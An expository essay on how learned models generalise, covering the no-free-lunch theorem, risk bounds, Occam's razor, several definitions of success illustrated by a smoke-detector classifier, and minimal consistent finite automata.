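# What it means for a learned model to generalise well, and why the simplest consistent model is used as a stand-in

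## What it means to generalise, and why examples alone cannot decide it

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that somebody wrote. A spam filter, for example, starts with thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and produces a rule that can sort any email. People have already sorted the starting emails, so the rule is useful only for other emails, and it generalises well if it sorts those correctly. But many rules give the same answers for the starting emails and different answers for the rest.

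The *sample* is the finite set of examples given to the learner, usually inputs with labels. A *hypothesis*, or model, is a candidate rule that assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs that nobody has labelled. The *target* is the rule that produced the labels. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it agrees with every example in the sample. The *model class* is the set of hypotheses the learner can choose from.

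Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every mango is then a point in a square, and every hypothesis shades the part of the square where mangoes are supposed to be good. The mangoes the shopper has already eaten may leave only a narrow band of possible hypotheses if the model class contains only those that divide the square with a straight line, but if it contains every possible shading, every other point in the square could still be good or bad.

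### Risk and the generalisation gap

To score a hypothesis on future inputs, one has to assume something about where those inputs will come from. The usual assumption is that examples are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed: every example, past or future, comes separately from one fixed distribution D over pairs of input and label. For the shopper, this means that tomorrow's stall holds the same mix of mangoes as yesterday's. The distribution may be noisy, so that two mangoes of the same colour and softness turn out differently, and nobody needs to know what it is. The *risk* of a hypothesis h is the probability that it errs on a new example (X, Y) from D:

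R(h) = Pr[h(X) ≠ Y]

Its error rate on a sample S of n examples is something one can simply count:

R_S(h) = (number of examples in S that h labels wrongly) / n

The *generalisation gap* is the distance between the two, |R(h) − R_S(h)|.

A hypothesis can have a small gap and still have a high risk. If it mislabels 40% of the sample and 40% of everything else, its gap is zero but its risk is 40%. A consistent hypothesis makes no errors on the sample, so its gap equals its risk. Risk is only one way to define success, and someone who needs the exact target, or who will use the rule on inputs from another source, may want a different one.

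### Three bits and five labels

A very small case shows how little a sample settles. Lin, in *Feasibility of Learning*, a lecture handout from National Taiwan University, takes as inputs the eight strings of three bits and as labels a circle or a cross. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight inputs, so 256 possible targets. The learner then sees five labelled inputs: 000 and 011 have a circle, while 001, 010 and 100 have a cross. That removes all but eight of the 256 rules. The eight survivors agree on the sample, by construction, and between them they label the other three inputs in every possible way:

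| Unlabelled input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | × | × | × | × |
| 110 | ○ | ○ | × | × | ○ | ○ | × | × |
| 111 | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ | × |

Some of these have natural descriptions. Rule B is parity, which gives a circle if the number of ones is even and a cross if it is odd. Rule A gives a cross to strings with exactly one 1 and a circle to the rest. Most people who look at the five examples will probably think of one of these two rules, which differ only on 111, and nothing in the sample favours either.

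Suppose a learner picks B. If the target is B, it gets all three unseen labels right. Three of the other targets (A, D and F) differ from B in one place, so it gets two right for each of those. It gets one right for each of C, E and H, and none for G. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct labels over eight targets, an average of 1.5 out of 3. The average is the same whichever rule the learner picks, because the eight targets contain every combination of the three missing labels. A learner that ignores the sample and always answers "circle" also averages 1.5, as does one that guesses by flipping a coin.

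### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved the general result, now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Its simplest form assumes a finite set of inputs, two possible labels, and a sample that leaves some inputs out. Any learner's error rate on the inputs outside the sample, averaged over all possible targets with equal weight, is 1/2. The proof uses the same reasoning as the three-bit tally. Whatever the sample contains, half of the targets consistent with it give each unseen input a circle, and the other half give it a cross.

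Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, holds back part of the sample, trains each learner on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most errors. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) concluded from the theorem that there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets for which anti-cross-validation does better on unseen inputs as targets for which it does worse.

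The result depends entirely on giving all targets equal weight, which treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, unrelated to any label already seen. Rao and colleagues objected to an early version of the result in 1995, arguing that learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there.

Wolpert's answer, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), is that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and does not recommend it as a belief about the world. He adds that merely pointing out that real targets are not uniformly distributed does not help, since they might be non-uniform in a way that hurts one's favourite learner. He seems right on this point, because if rule G occurs more often than the other seven, a learner that settles on B will do worse than a coin flip.

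In 1996, Wolpert also concluded that the burden of proof falls on whoever uses a learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think it falls on Wolpert instead, because his claim that all learners are equivalent depends on weighting all targets equally, and he needs to justify that choice. Wolpert did offer a justification, which is that no learner does better than another when results are averaged over all possible ways of weighting targets. But this average assumes equal weights again, this time for the weightings themselves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that it means much to speak of the probability of a whole target, as if the laws of the universe had been drawn at random.

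They keep a weaker statement that needs no weights, which is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the three-bit case, if the target is G, a learner that settles on B gets every unseen label wrong, while one that settles on G gets them all right. So no learner of this kind is universal, and each must have an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the sample equally well. The bias can be a restriction, where the model class leaves out some hypotheses, or a preference, where the learner ranks the hypotheses it has.

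### Guarantees relative to a model class

This seems to leave every learning method in need of a defence that nobody can give. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods take two inputs, a sample and a model class, and that the user supplies the class. A Bayesian learner, for example, has no defined output until someone gives it a prior, which is a weighting of the hypotheses. One can then ask whether the method does well *given* the class, and mathematics can help answer that question.

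The argument starts from a single hypothesis, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Under the i.i.d. assumption, its error rate on a sample of n examples is probably close to its risk. Lin uses Hoeffding's inequality for this:

Pr[ |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

With a thousand examples, the chance that the two differ by more than five percentage points is below 1.4% for any target and any distribution.

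A learner, however, picks its hypothesis after looking at the data, and the inequality only covers a hypothesis fixed in advance. Lin imagines a class of 150 students who each toss a fair coin five times. The chance that at least one of them gets five heads is above 99%, so five heads would not be good evidence that a student has a special coin. Similarly, among many hypotheses, some will fit the sample by luck. We can account for this by adding up the chances of being misled by each hypothesis, which makes the right-hand side 2M exp(−2ε²n) for a class of M hypotheses. A larger class weakens the bound, but a modest increase in n can make up for it, because the bound grows only linearly with M and shrinks exponentially with n.

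Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this kind of reasoning to empirical risk minimisation, the method that returns whichever hypothesis in the class makes the fewest errors on the sample. For a finite class F, its expected risk exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most

√( ln|F| / 2n )

With a thousand examples, this is about 0.06 for a thousand hypotheses and about 0.08 for a million. Infinite classes need another measure of size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The opposite method, which returns the hypothesis with the *most* errors on the sample, is guaranteed to come equally close to the worst hypothesis in F. So, given the class, there is a good reason to prefer the method that minimises errors on the sample.

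This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem partly because the two results measure different things. Risk covers all inputs, including those in the sample, while Wolpert counts only the unseen ones. In the three-bit case, if the eight inputs are equally likely, a consistent rule is wrong on about 1.5 of them on average, a risk of 19%, but it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. Wolpert insists that, however large the set of inputs, a bound on risk does not give a bound on expected error outside the sample without an assumption about targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that in practice the two measures are often nearly equal, which is plausible for inputs such as photographs, where a new input is rarely an exact copy of an old one.

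The answer is mostly that the guarantee is relative to the best hypothesis in F. If all targets are weighted equally and there are very many inputs, even the best hypothesis in a class of modest size has a risk close to 1/2 for almost every target. The guarantee still holds then, but it is of little use. It is useful only if the user has picked a class that contains a good hypothesis.

The three-bit example shows this too. Suppose the class contains only the parity rules, each of which labels a string by whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is even or odd. There are sixteen such rules, and only B fits the five examples, so the learner can now label all three unseen inputs. Those labels are all correct if the target is a parity rule, but all wrong if it is G. With the full class of 256 rules, the same five examples allow any labelling of the unseen inputs.

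Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have solved the problem of induction. The model class and the i.i.d. assumption still need justification, which will rest on earlier inferences that also need justifying. They also concede that the method is much harder to separate from the model class in deep neural networks.

### Minimality and Occam's razor

Even a well-chosen class usually contains many hypotheses that fit the sample, and empirical risk minimisation does not choose among them. The most common way to choose is *minimality*, which means taking the smallest consistent hypothesis under some stated measure of size. The measure might be the number of states in an automaton, the length of a formula or program, or the norm of a network's weights (roughly, how large they are taken together). Much of this rule's appeal is that one can apply it without knowing anything about the subject.

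Choosing the simplest rule requires a measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure can determine which rule is chosen. A rule for bit strings can be written as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one bit at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. Let a circle mean "accept". A one-state machine treats all strings alike, so it cannot fit the five examples. Some two-state machines do fit them, and every one that does computes parity, rule B, on three-bit strings.

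We can also write the rules as formulas of the form "this and this, or that and that", and measure a formula's length by how often it mentions a bit. The shortest formula that fits the sample is rule G, "all three bits are 0, or the last two are both 1", which has five mentions. Parity takes twelve. So the smallest automaton and the shortest formula both fit the sample but give different outputs on every unseen input. If the formula language also has a symbol for "exclusive or", parity needs only three mentions, and G is no longer the shortest.

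Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language in which it is complex.

The smallest rule may also not be the one that people wanted. Lin quotes a popular brain-teaser in which (5, 3, 2) gives 151022, and the reader has to say what (7, 2, 5) gives. The puzzle's designer wants 143547, which is the product of the first two numbers, followed by the product of the first and third, followed by the sum of those products minus the second number. That is the *intended rule*, the one that whoever set the task wanted the learner to find. The rule "always answer 151022" fits the single example just as well and is much shorter.

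People who defend minimality usually appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. The name covers several claims that need quite different support.

One claim is that simple models are convenient, because they need less memory and computation and a person may be able to read and check them. This is often true, but it has no bearing on whether they predict well. Someone who must explain a decision to a customer may sensibly accept a few more errors in exchange for a rule that fits on a page.

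A bolder claim is that the simpler of two consistent hypotheses will have the lower risk. This is false when all targets are weighted equally, because a learner that always picks the smallest consistent rule still averages 1.5 correct labels out of three, the same as every other learner. A related claim about model classes is true. The bound above tightens as the class shrinks, so Sterkenburg argues that someone who wants a good guarantee has reason to choose a small class, as long as it is not so small that everything in it is bad. This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, or even that the hypotheses are, since a class of a thousand very complicated rules gets the same bound as a class of a thousand short ones. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 and wrote that simplicity played an "only incidental" role in the analysis. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that gives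 a comparable guarantee based on the simplicity of an individual model.

The remaining claim, that the world is simple, would make a preference for short hypotheses a good bias, because the targets that actually turn up would tend to have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this hard to believe about the world in general. They also note that the success of machine learning may be evidence for the claim, but that using the claim to explain that success would then be circular. They are more interested in weaker versions of the claim. The data may be simple because of how people collect, sort and label them, or particular domains, such as photographs, may have a structure that suits particular learners. Researchers can test whether real data are compressible.

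Choosing the simplest consistent model helps only if the world is simple in the language the learner uses to describe it. If the true rule is parity, a learner that looks for the smallest automaton does well, but in the three-bit case a learner that looks for the shortest and-or formula gets all three answers wrong.

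## One classifier judged by several definitions of success

Suppose a building has twenty smoke detectors, each of which reports 1 while it works and 0 once it has failed. Together they send one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings of twenty bits. A classifier has to flag only the all-zero string, which means that no detector is working. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), by György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes this task without the detectors. This section judges the simplest imaginable classifier, which never flags anything.

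### Four verdicts on the same rule

If all strings are equally likely, the never-flag rule errs only on the all-zero string, which is one input in 1,048,576, so its risk is about 0.0001%. A random sample of 1,000 strings has less than a 0.1% chance of containing that string, so the rule will almost always fit the sample perfectly. Judged by risk, the rule generalises very well, even though it misses the only string it should flag.

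If success means giving the right label to every possible input, the rule fails, and it gets no credit for the other 1,048,575 strings.

Success can also mean low risk on inputs from a different source, with the labelling rule unchanged. The never-flag rule's risk is then the probability of the all-zero string under the new source. Treating all strings as equally likely was not a sensible assumption for detectors, since a power cut can take out all twenty at once. If engineers use this rule only after suspected power cuts, and half of the strings they see are all-zero, its risk is 50%. A classifier can also cause such a change. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of predicting congestion on a network link from past data. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the predictions stop being correct.

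The last option is to weight errors by the harm they do. A broad rule that flags the all-zero string and the twenty strings with a single 1 makes twenty errors, all false alarms, so its risk is twenty times that of the never-flag rule. But if one missed failure does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the never-flag rule does fifty times as much harm as the broad rule. The two rules are equally harmful when a miss does as much harm as twenty false alarms.

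| Definition of success | Never flag | Flag strings with at most one 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, all strings equally likely | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 in 1,048,576 |
| Right on every input | no | no |
| Risk, half the inputs all-zero and the others equally likely | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Average cost per input, in false alarms, if a miss costs 1,000 | about 0.00095 | about 0.00002 |

There is a general recipe for taking costs into account, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: give each input the label with the lowest expected cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. If an input needs a flag with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of c(1 − p) and not flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − c)p.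 So one should flag whenever p is at least c. The whole classifier then has the score

expected cost = c × Pr(false alarm) + (1 − c) × Pr(miss)

At c = 1/2 this is half the risk. Anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy, the share of labels they get right, therefore assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Accuracy was still the most common measure for such classifiers at two of the three 2024 conferences they surveyed, with a share above 50% at both.

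For the detectors, if missing a string that deserves a flag is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, c is about 0.1%. Someone who has never seen an all-zero string but thinks there is a 1% chance that it deserves a flag should flag it, because 1% is above c. Knowing how bad each error is can therefore be enough to decide what to do when the data don't show which rule is true, though the 1% estimate cannot come from the sample.

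The sample does not determine which definition to use either. About 98% of random samples of 1,000 strings contain none of the 21 strings with at most one 1, and on those samples the never-flag rule, the broad rule and the exact rule all fit perfectly. Minimality breaks the tie in favour of the never-flag rule, which needs one state as an automaton, while the exact rule needs two and the broad rule three. A learner that takes the smallest consistent automaton will therefore never flag anything. Whether that is a good choice depends on which definition of success in the table is used. Even a complete list of all 1,048,576 strings with their labels, which would identify the target, would not show how often each string will occur next year or how much damage a missed failure does.

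### Being right on every input

György and colleagues argue that some tasks require exact correctness. They take the term *exact learning* from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who in 1988 studied learners that identify a rule by asking a teacher questions. Under a related, older standard, identification in the limit, the learner must settle on a correct hypothesis after finitely many examples and never change it.

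Their definition takes the probability that a hypothesis h errs on each single input, and then the largest of these probabilities:

L*(h) = max over all inputs x of Pr[h(x) ≠ Y | X = x]

If the labels contain no noise, L* is 0 for a hypothesis that is right everywhere and 1 for every other hypothesis.

L* is also the highest risk h can have under any distribution of inputs, as long as the labelling rule stays the same. The risk under a distribution is a weighted average of the errors on single inputs, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. A distribution that always produces the worst input reaches that term. For the never-flag rule, that distribution produces only the all-zero string, and the risk is 100%. The shifted-distribution standard therefore becomes exact correctness when one has no idea which shift to expect.

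György and colleagues think that developers of general-purpose AI systems are in this position, because they cannot know what users will ask. Developers train a model on broad data, test it on benchmarks, find a weakness, add data to cover it and train again. György and colleagues take this cycle as a sign that developers want correctness everywhere but train for a good average. They limit the claim to tasks where clear rules determine the right answer to every well-formed question, such as arithmetic, tax calculations, insurance payouts or checking a formal proof. In a long deduction, one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They do not demand correctness everywhere in image or speech recognition, where only data define the right answer.

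The difference shows up in an experiment with small logic puzzles, in which a model gets some facts and if-then rules and must say whether a statement follows. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to near-perfect accuracy on puzzles generated in one way, but it did badly on puzzles of the same form generated in another way. György and colleagues trained a transformer to write out its reasoning steps as well. It scored 100% on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on and 99.9% on the other kind. This more or less solves the problem for anyone who wants low risk, but the model is still not exact, because it gets some puzzles wrong.

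How much data would exactness take? Suppose the target is either "flag the all-zero string" or "flag nothing", and the learner sees n random strings. The two targets give identical samples unless the all-zero string turns up. The chance that it does not is

(1 − 1/2²⁰)ⁿ ≥ 1 − n/2²⁰

which is at least 1/2 as long as n is no more than 524,288. When the samples are identical, the learner returns the same hypothesis for both targets, so it is wrong about at least one. Its failure probabilities for the two targets therefore add up to at least 1/2, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The general theorem replaces 1/2²⁰ with the smallest probability δ that any two hypotheses in the class disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2δ) examples, every learner fails on some target with probability at least 1/4.

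For strings of d bits, low risk takes far fewer examples than exactness. Both targets are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, and a number of examples that grows roughly as d² is enough to bring the risk of a consistent linear classifier below 1/d. The number needed for exactness doubles with every extra bit and reaches about 6 × 10²⁹ at 100 bits.

The theorem can require many examples even when flagged strings are common. György and colleagues give an example with balanced labels, in which each half of the 20-bit string represents a number. One target flags strings where the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other flags strings where it is strictly larger. Each flags about half of all strings, and they disagree only on ties, which make up one string in 1,024. The theorem then requires at least 512 examples, which is easy to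 get, but for two 50-bit numbers it requires about 560 trillion.

These bounds concern only the worst target in a class. A learner that always answers "at least as large", whatever the sample, needs no data if that is the target. György and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version for learners with no such built-in preference. Many standard networks treat all input positions alike and both labels alike. If we swap the two halves of the string and swap the two labels, "at least as large" becomes "strictly larger". A learner unaffected by both swaps must fail equally often on the two targets, so the bound applies to each.

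A teacher who already knows the target can avoid these problems by choosing the examples. György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, or 42 for 20-bit strings, are always enough for the maximum-margin classifier, which picks the linear rule that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The detector task needs only 21, namely the all-zero string and the twenty strings with a single 1. This classifier is also minimal in a sense, because the widest margin corresponds to the smallest weights that separate the examples by a fixed amount. But the right examples depend on the learner as well as the target, and György and colleagues expect a neural network to do very badly with so few.

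Checking for exactness is hard too. A computer can run through a million strings, but not through every pair of 50-bit numbers. Ordinary training may also eventually remove every mistake that matters in practice. György and colleagues reply that as societies give AI systems more power, even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable if they could lead to catastrophe. This seems right, but their argument depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Exactness ignores harm, so the broad rule, with its twenty false alarms, gets the same score as the rule that lets the building burn down.

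### A bound without probabilities

Any judgement based on risk assumes a distribution of inputs. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, even in principle. We can compare a model's error counts on two datasets, but the distribution is a theoretical construct that we cannot observe in any finite dataset. We might find with a statistical test that this year's detector reports differ from last year's, but finding no difference would not show that next year's will come from the same source. In *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) go further and argue that no such true distributions exist in social settings.

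Raginsky and Recht start with geometry and leave probability until the end. Their clearest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds the results to predict a number, w·x. The norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Many choices of w may fit the old data exactly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest norm, w_old. When new data arrive, let w_both be the smallest-norm choice that fits the old and new data together, assuming one exists, and let g = w_both − w_old.

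Both choices fit the old data, so g·x = 0 for every old input. On a new input, w_both gives the right answer, so the error of w_old is g·x. Any error w_old makes therefore comes from a difference between the two choices that does not affect the output on any old input.

Let D² be the largest mean squared output on the new inputs among all weight vectors of norm 1 that give zero on every old input. D² measures how different the new inputs are from the old ones. Since the difference g is one of these vectors multiplied by ‖g‖, the mean squared error of w_old on the new data is at most D²‖g‖².

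Finally, w_old must be at right angles to g. If it were not, we could add or subtract a little of g and get a shorter vector that still fits the old data. Pythagoras' theorem then gives ‖g‖² = ‖w_both‖² − ‖w_old‖², and so

mean squared error on new data ≤ D² × (‖w_both‖² − ‖w_old‖²)

New error is at most the squared dissimilarity times the growth in squared norm needed to fit everything.

As an example of the bound, suppose the old data are a single input (1, 0) with the answer 1, so w_old = (1, 0), with squared norm 1. The new input is (1, 1), with the answer 3. Fitting both points requires w_both = (1, 2), with squared norm 5. For a single new input, D is its distance from the nearest combination of old inputs, which here is 1. The bound is therefore 1 × (5 − 1) = 4. The prediction from w_old is 1, which misses by 2, so the squared error is 4, equal to the bound.

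Raginsky and Recht credit the core of this result to Golomb and Weinberger (1959). They also show that it cannot be improved in general, because some function that fits the old data always comes arbitrarily close to the limit. Adding the i.i.d. assumption gives a more familiar kind of guarantee. Suppose some w* fits all possible data and no input is longer than R. As examples arrive one at a time, the squared norm of the learner's solution never exceeds ‖w*‖², so over n examples it grows by an average of at most ‖w*‖²/n per example. For at least one sample size up to n, the expected squared error is then at most R²‖w*‖²/n.

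This gives a conditional reason to choose the smallest-norm solution. A small norm on the old data is not enough by itself, because the bound depends on how much the norm has to grow afterwards, which depends on labels not yet seen. D can be calculated without labels, but only after someone has chosen the features and the norm.

The detector task shows how much the choice of features matters. Let the answer be 1 for the all-zero string and 0 for every other string, and suppose every label in the old data is 0, so that w_old is zero and has the smallest possible norm. If we give every string its own feature, the all-zero string is at distance 1 from all the others, the norm grows by 1, and the bound correctly allows a squared error of 1. If we instead use the twenty bits and a constant as features, a varied sample soon makes D equal to 0, because the all-zero string is then a combination of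 strings already seen. This does not guarantee safety. No linear model with these features gives 0 on the whole sample and 1 on the all-zero string, so w_both does not exist and the bound does not apply.

### How people generalise

A person told what the detectors are for would flag the all-zero string without seeing any examples. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2025) compare how people and machines generalise, and find three notions of generalisation in cognitive science and AI research. Generalisation can be a process, such as forming a concept from examples, extending it to new situations or carrying it over to another field by analogy. It can be the product of that process, such as a category, a rule or a probability distribution. It can also be the application of that product to new data. Risk, exactness and the above bound all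 concern this third notion.

On their account, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can combine and transfer, helped by common sense from evolution and experience. Statistical learners tend to produce patterns and probability distributions, which often fail on inputs too far from the training data. These different processes yield different products, which then behave differently on new cases. A model *undergeneralises* when a change that should not matter, such as a slight camera movement, alters its output. It *overgeneralises* when it confidently ignores a difference that does matter, as the never-flag rule does with the all-zero string.

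Ilievski and colleagues contrast the families of methods rather coarsely, giving each a plus or a minus for each ability. Statistical methods get a minus for learning from a few samples, although in the same paper they call the few-example learning of language models remarkable. More usefully, they argue that what counts as success depends on the purpose. A system should memorise that Paris is the capital of France, but it should recognise a vase it has never seen. Ilievski and colleagues think that people and machines can usually work together if their outputs agree. But if a model and a doctor diagnose different types of tumour, the doctor also needs to know how the model reached its diagnosis.

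### What the application has to supply

Once someone has chosen an application, much of the rest is mathematics. We can work out when to flag from the costs and reliable probabilities. A set of possible input distributions determines the worst risk, and a choice of features and norm determines D.

The costs are often the hardest part to obtain. A bank can look up how much it lost to fraud, but *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that no such record exists for misjudging a borderline online comment. The paper proposes estimating this cost from how much the people who label the comments disagree. If they split 6 to 4 on whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, and if they agree 10 to 0, a wrong answer is a clear failure. Flores and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, a miss can lead to death and a false alarm to needless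 treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these harms differently, so one value of c will not suit all of them.

The application also determines what the learner has to produce. It may need to generate new valid strings instead of labelling given ones. Raman et al. (2025), in *Generation Through the Lens of Learning Theory*, prove that either task can be possible for a hypothesis class when the other is not.

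When all targets count equally, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single measure of simplicity that works for every application. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes the stronger claim that no ranking of hypotheses that tracks successful generalisation can be independent of the domain. On this view, low-norm networks do well on photographs because the functions they compute fit the relevant features of photographs, and calling those functions simple does not explain their success. The detectors are a small example of this dependence on the domain. If an engineer adds the all-zero string, labelled "flag", to a random sample of 1,000, the smallest consistent automaton will almost certainly be the exact rule, but she has to know beforehand which string to add.

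## The smallest automaton consistent with labelled strings

The smallest automaton consistent with the smoke detector engineer's labelled strings was wrong until the engineer added one particular string. We can work out which strings have this effect for automata in general, and why. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, mostly without assuming any distribution of inputs.

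A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) starts in a fixed state and reads a string one letter at a time. The current state and the letter determine the next state. The DFA accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Moore (2019), in *Automata, languages, and grammars*, gives the example of a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's with no two b's in a row. It has a starting state for "the last letter was not b", a second state for "the last letter was b", and a third, the only one that rejects, which it enters on seeing two b's in a row and never leaves.

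The strings that a machine accepts form its *language*, and a language is *regular* if it is the language of some DFA. The size of a DFA is its number of states. The counts below are for complete machines, which have a next state for every letter in every state. Some authors let a machine stop and reject when it has no next state, which can reduce the count by one.

The learner gets finite lists of accepted and rejected strings and has to find a DFA with as few states as possible that accepts every string in the first list and rejects every string in the second. Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) call this a minimal separating DFA in *DFAMiner*. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) includes minimality in its definition of learning from a given sample, so a learner succeeds if it returns the smallest consistent DFA, regardless of how that DFA classifies other strings.

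Sometimes the smallest consistent automaton is itself the goal. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) mentions compact descriptions of software bugs as one use, where the unlabelled strings can be ones that don't matter. Dell'Erba and colleagues looked for the smallest automata that can decide the winner of certain two-player games, because they wanted to know the size. But a learner that has to label new strings correctly uses the smallest automaton as a stand-in for an unknown target. Finding the smallest automaton is computationally hard in general, and even a learner with unlimited time may find one that differs from the target.

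### One smallest machine for a whole language

Suppose first that we know the label of every string. Two strings u and v are *equivalent* for a language L if no continuation tells them apart:

u ~ v if, for every string w, uw is in L exactly when vw is in L

This is the Myhill–Nerode equivalence, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode. In Moore's example, a and ba are equivalent because, whatever string is appended to both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. The strings a and b are not equivalent, because appending b to each gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. All strings fall into three classes, one for each of the three states.

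This works for every regular language. If two strings lead a DFA to the same state, it treats any continuation of them alike, so strings from different classes need different states. A DFA for L therefore needs at least as many states as L has classes, and that many is enough because the classes can serve as the states. On reading the letter a, the machine goes from the class of u to the class of ua, which is the same class whichever member u we started from. Any other DFA for L of this size also has exactly one state per class, with the same moves between them. So every regular language has a unique smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states.

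Other kinds of machine lack this property. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Zetzsche (2023), in *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning*, notes that two nondeterministic automata with different structures can both be the smallest for the same language. They can also be far smaller than any DFA for that language. By Moore's construction, eleven states are enough for the language of strings whose tenth-to-last letter is b, while a DFA needs at least 1,024. Because the smallest nondeterministic automata for a language all accept the same strings, the choice between them doesn't affect the labels.

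A finite sample leaves most strings unlabelled. Dell'Erba and colleagues treat the sample as a function with three values, accept, reject and don't care, and apply the same equivalence to this function. This again gives a unique smallest machine, but it outputs "don't care" for every unlabelled string, so it does not generalise. A learner that generalises has to assign accept or reject to the unlabelled strings, and there may be several ways to do so with the same number of states.

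### Lengths that are 2 or 4 modulo 6

We can see how this happens with a one-letter alphabet, where a string is just a length and each state has a single next state. Since there are finitely many states, the machine must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. So every one-letter DFA is a tail of states, possibly empty, that leads into a cycle.

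Suppose the target accepts a string if its length leaves remainder 2 or 4 when divided by 6, so it accepts lengths 2, 4, 8, 10, 14, 16 and so on. The smallest machine that does this is a cycle of six states, because no two of the lengths 0 to 5 are equivalent. Lengths 1 and 3 take the most extra letters to tell apart. The target rejects both, accepts both after one more letter, and rejects both after two. After three more letters they become 4, which it accepts, and 6, which it rejects.

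The learner first sees that lengths 2 and 4 are accepted and lengths 1 and 3 are rejected. A one-state machine gives every length the same label, so at least two states are needed. A two-state machine is either a cycle of two or a tail of one that leads into a cycle of one. The second kind gives all lengths from 1 upwards the same label, so only the cycle of two fits, and it accepts the even lengths. This smallest DFA is unique, and it is wrong only about multiples of 6. If future lengths are spread evenly over a long range, it mislabels about one in six.

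Adding a fifth label, which says that length 6 is rejected, rules out the even-length machine and raises the minimum from two states to five. Laumen and colleagues call two states of a partly explored machine *apart* if some continuation leads them to opposite labels, and the same idea works for lengths here. The lengths 0 to 4 are now all apart from one another, so they need five different states. For example, adding four letters to lengths 0 and 2 gives 4 and 6, which have opposite labels.

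If the machine has only five states, length 5 has to share one with an earlier length. It can't share with 1, because adding one letter would then put 2 and 6 in the same state, and they have opposite labels. It can't share with 3 for the same reason, since 4 and 6 also have opposite labels. If it shared with 4, the machine would stay in that state for all longer strings, so 4 and 6 would again get the same label. It can therefore share only with 0, which makes a cycle of five states, or with 2, which makes a tail of two states leading into a cycle of three. Both fit the sample, and each can either accept or reject length 0, so there are four smallest machines. The table shows the two that reject length 0, with ○ for accept and × for reject.

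| Length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 6 states | × | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | × | × | ○ | × | ○ |
| Even lengths, 2 states | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | ○ |
| Cycle of 5, 5 states | × | × | ○ | × | ○ | × | × | ○ | × | ○ | × |
| Tail of 2, cycle of 3, 5 states | × | × | ○ | × | ○ | ○ | × | ○ | ○ | × | ○ |

The cycle of five rejects length 8, but the machine with a tail accepts it. A learner that breaks the tie by tossing a coin will get length 8 right half the time. It will get length 7 wrong every time, because all four smallest machines accept it and the target does not. So agreement among the tied machines is not good evidence about the target.

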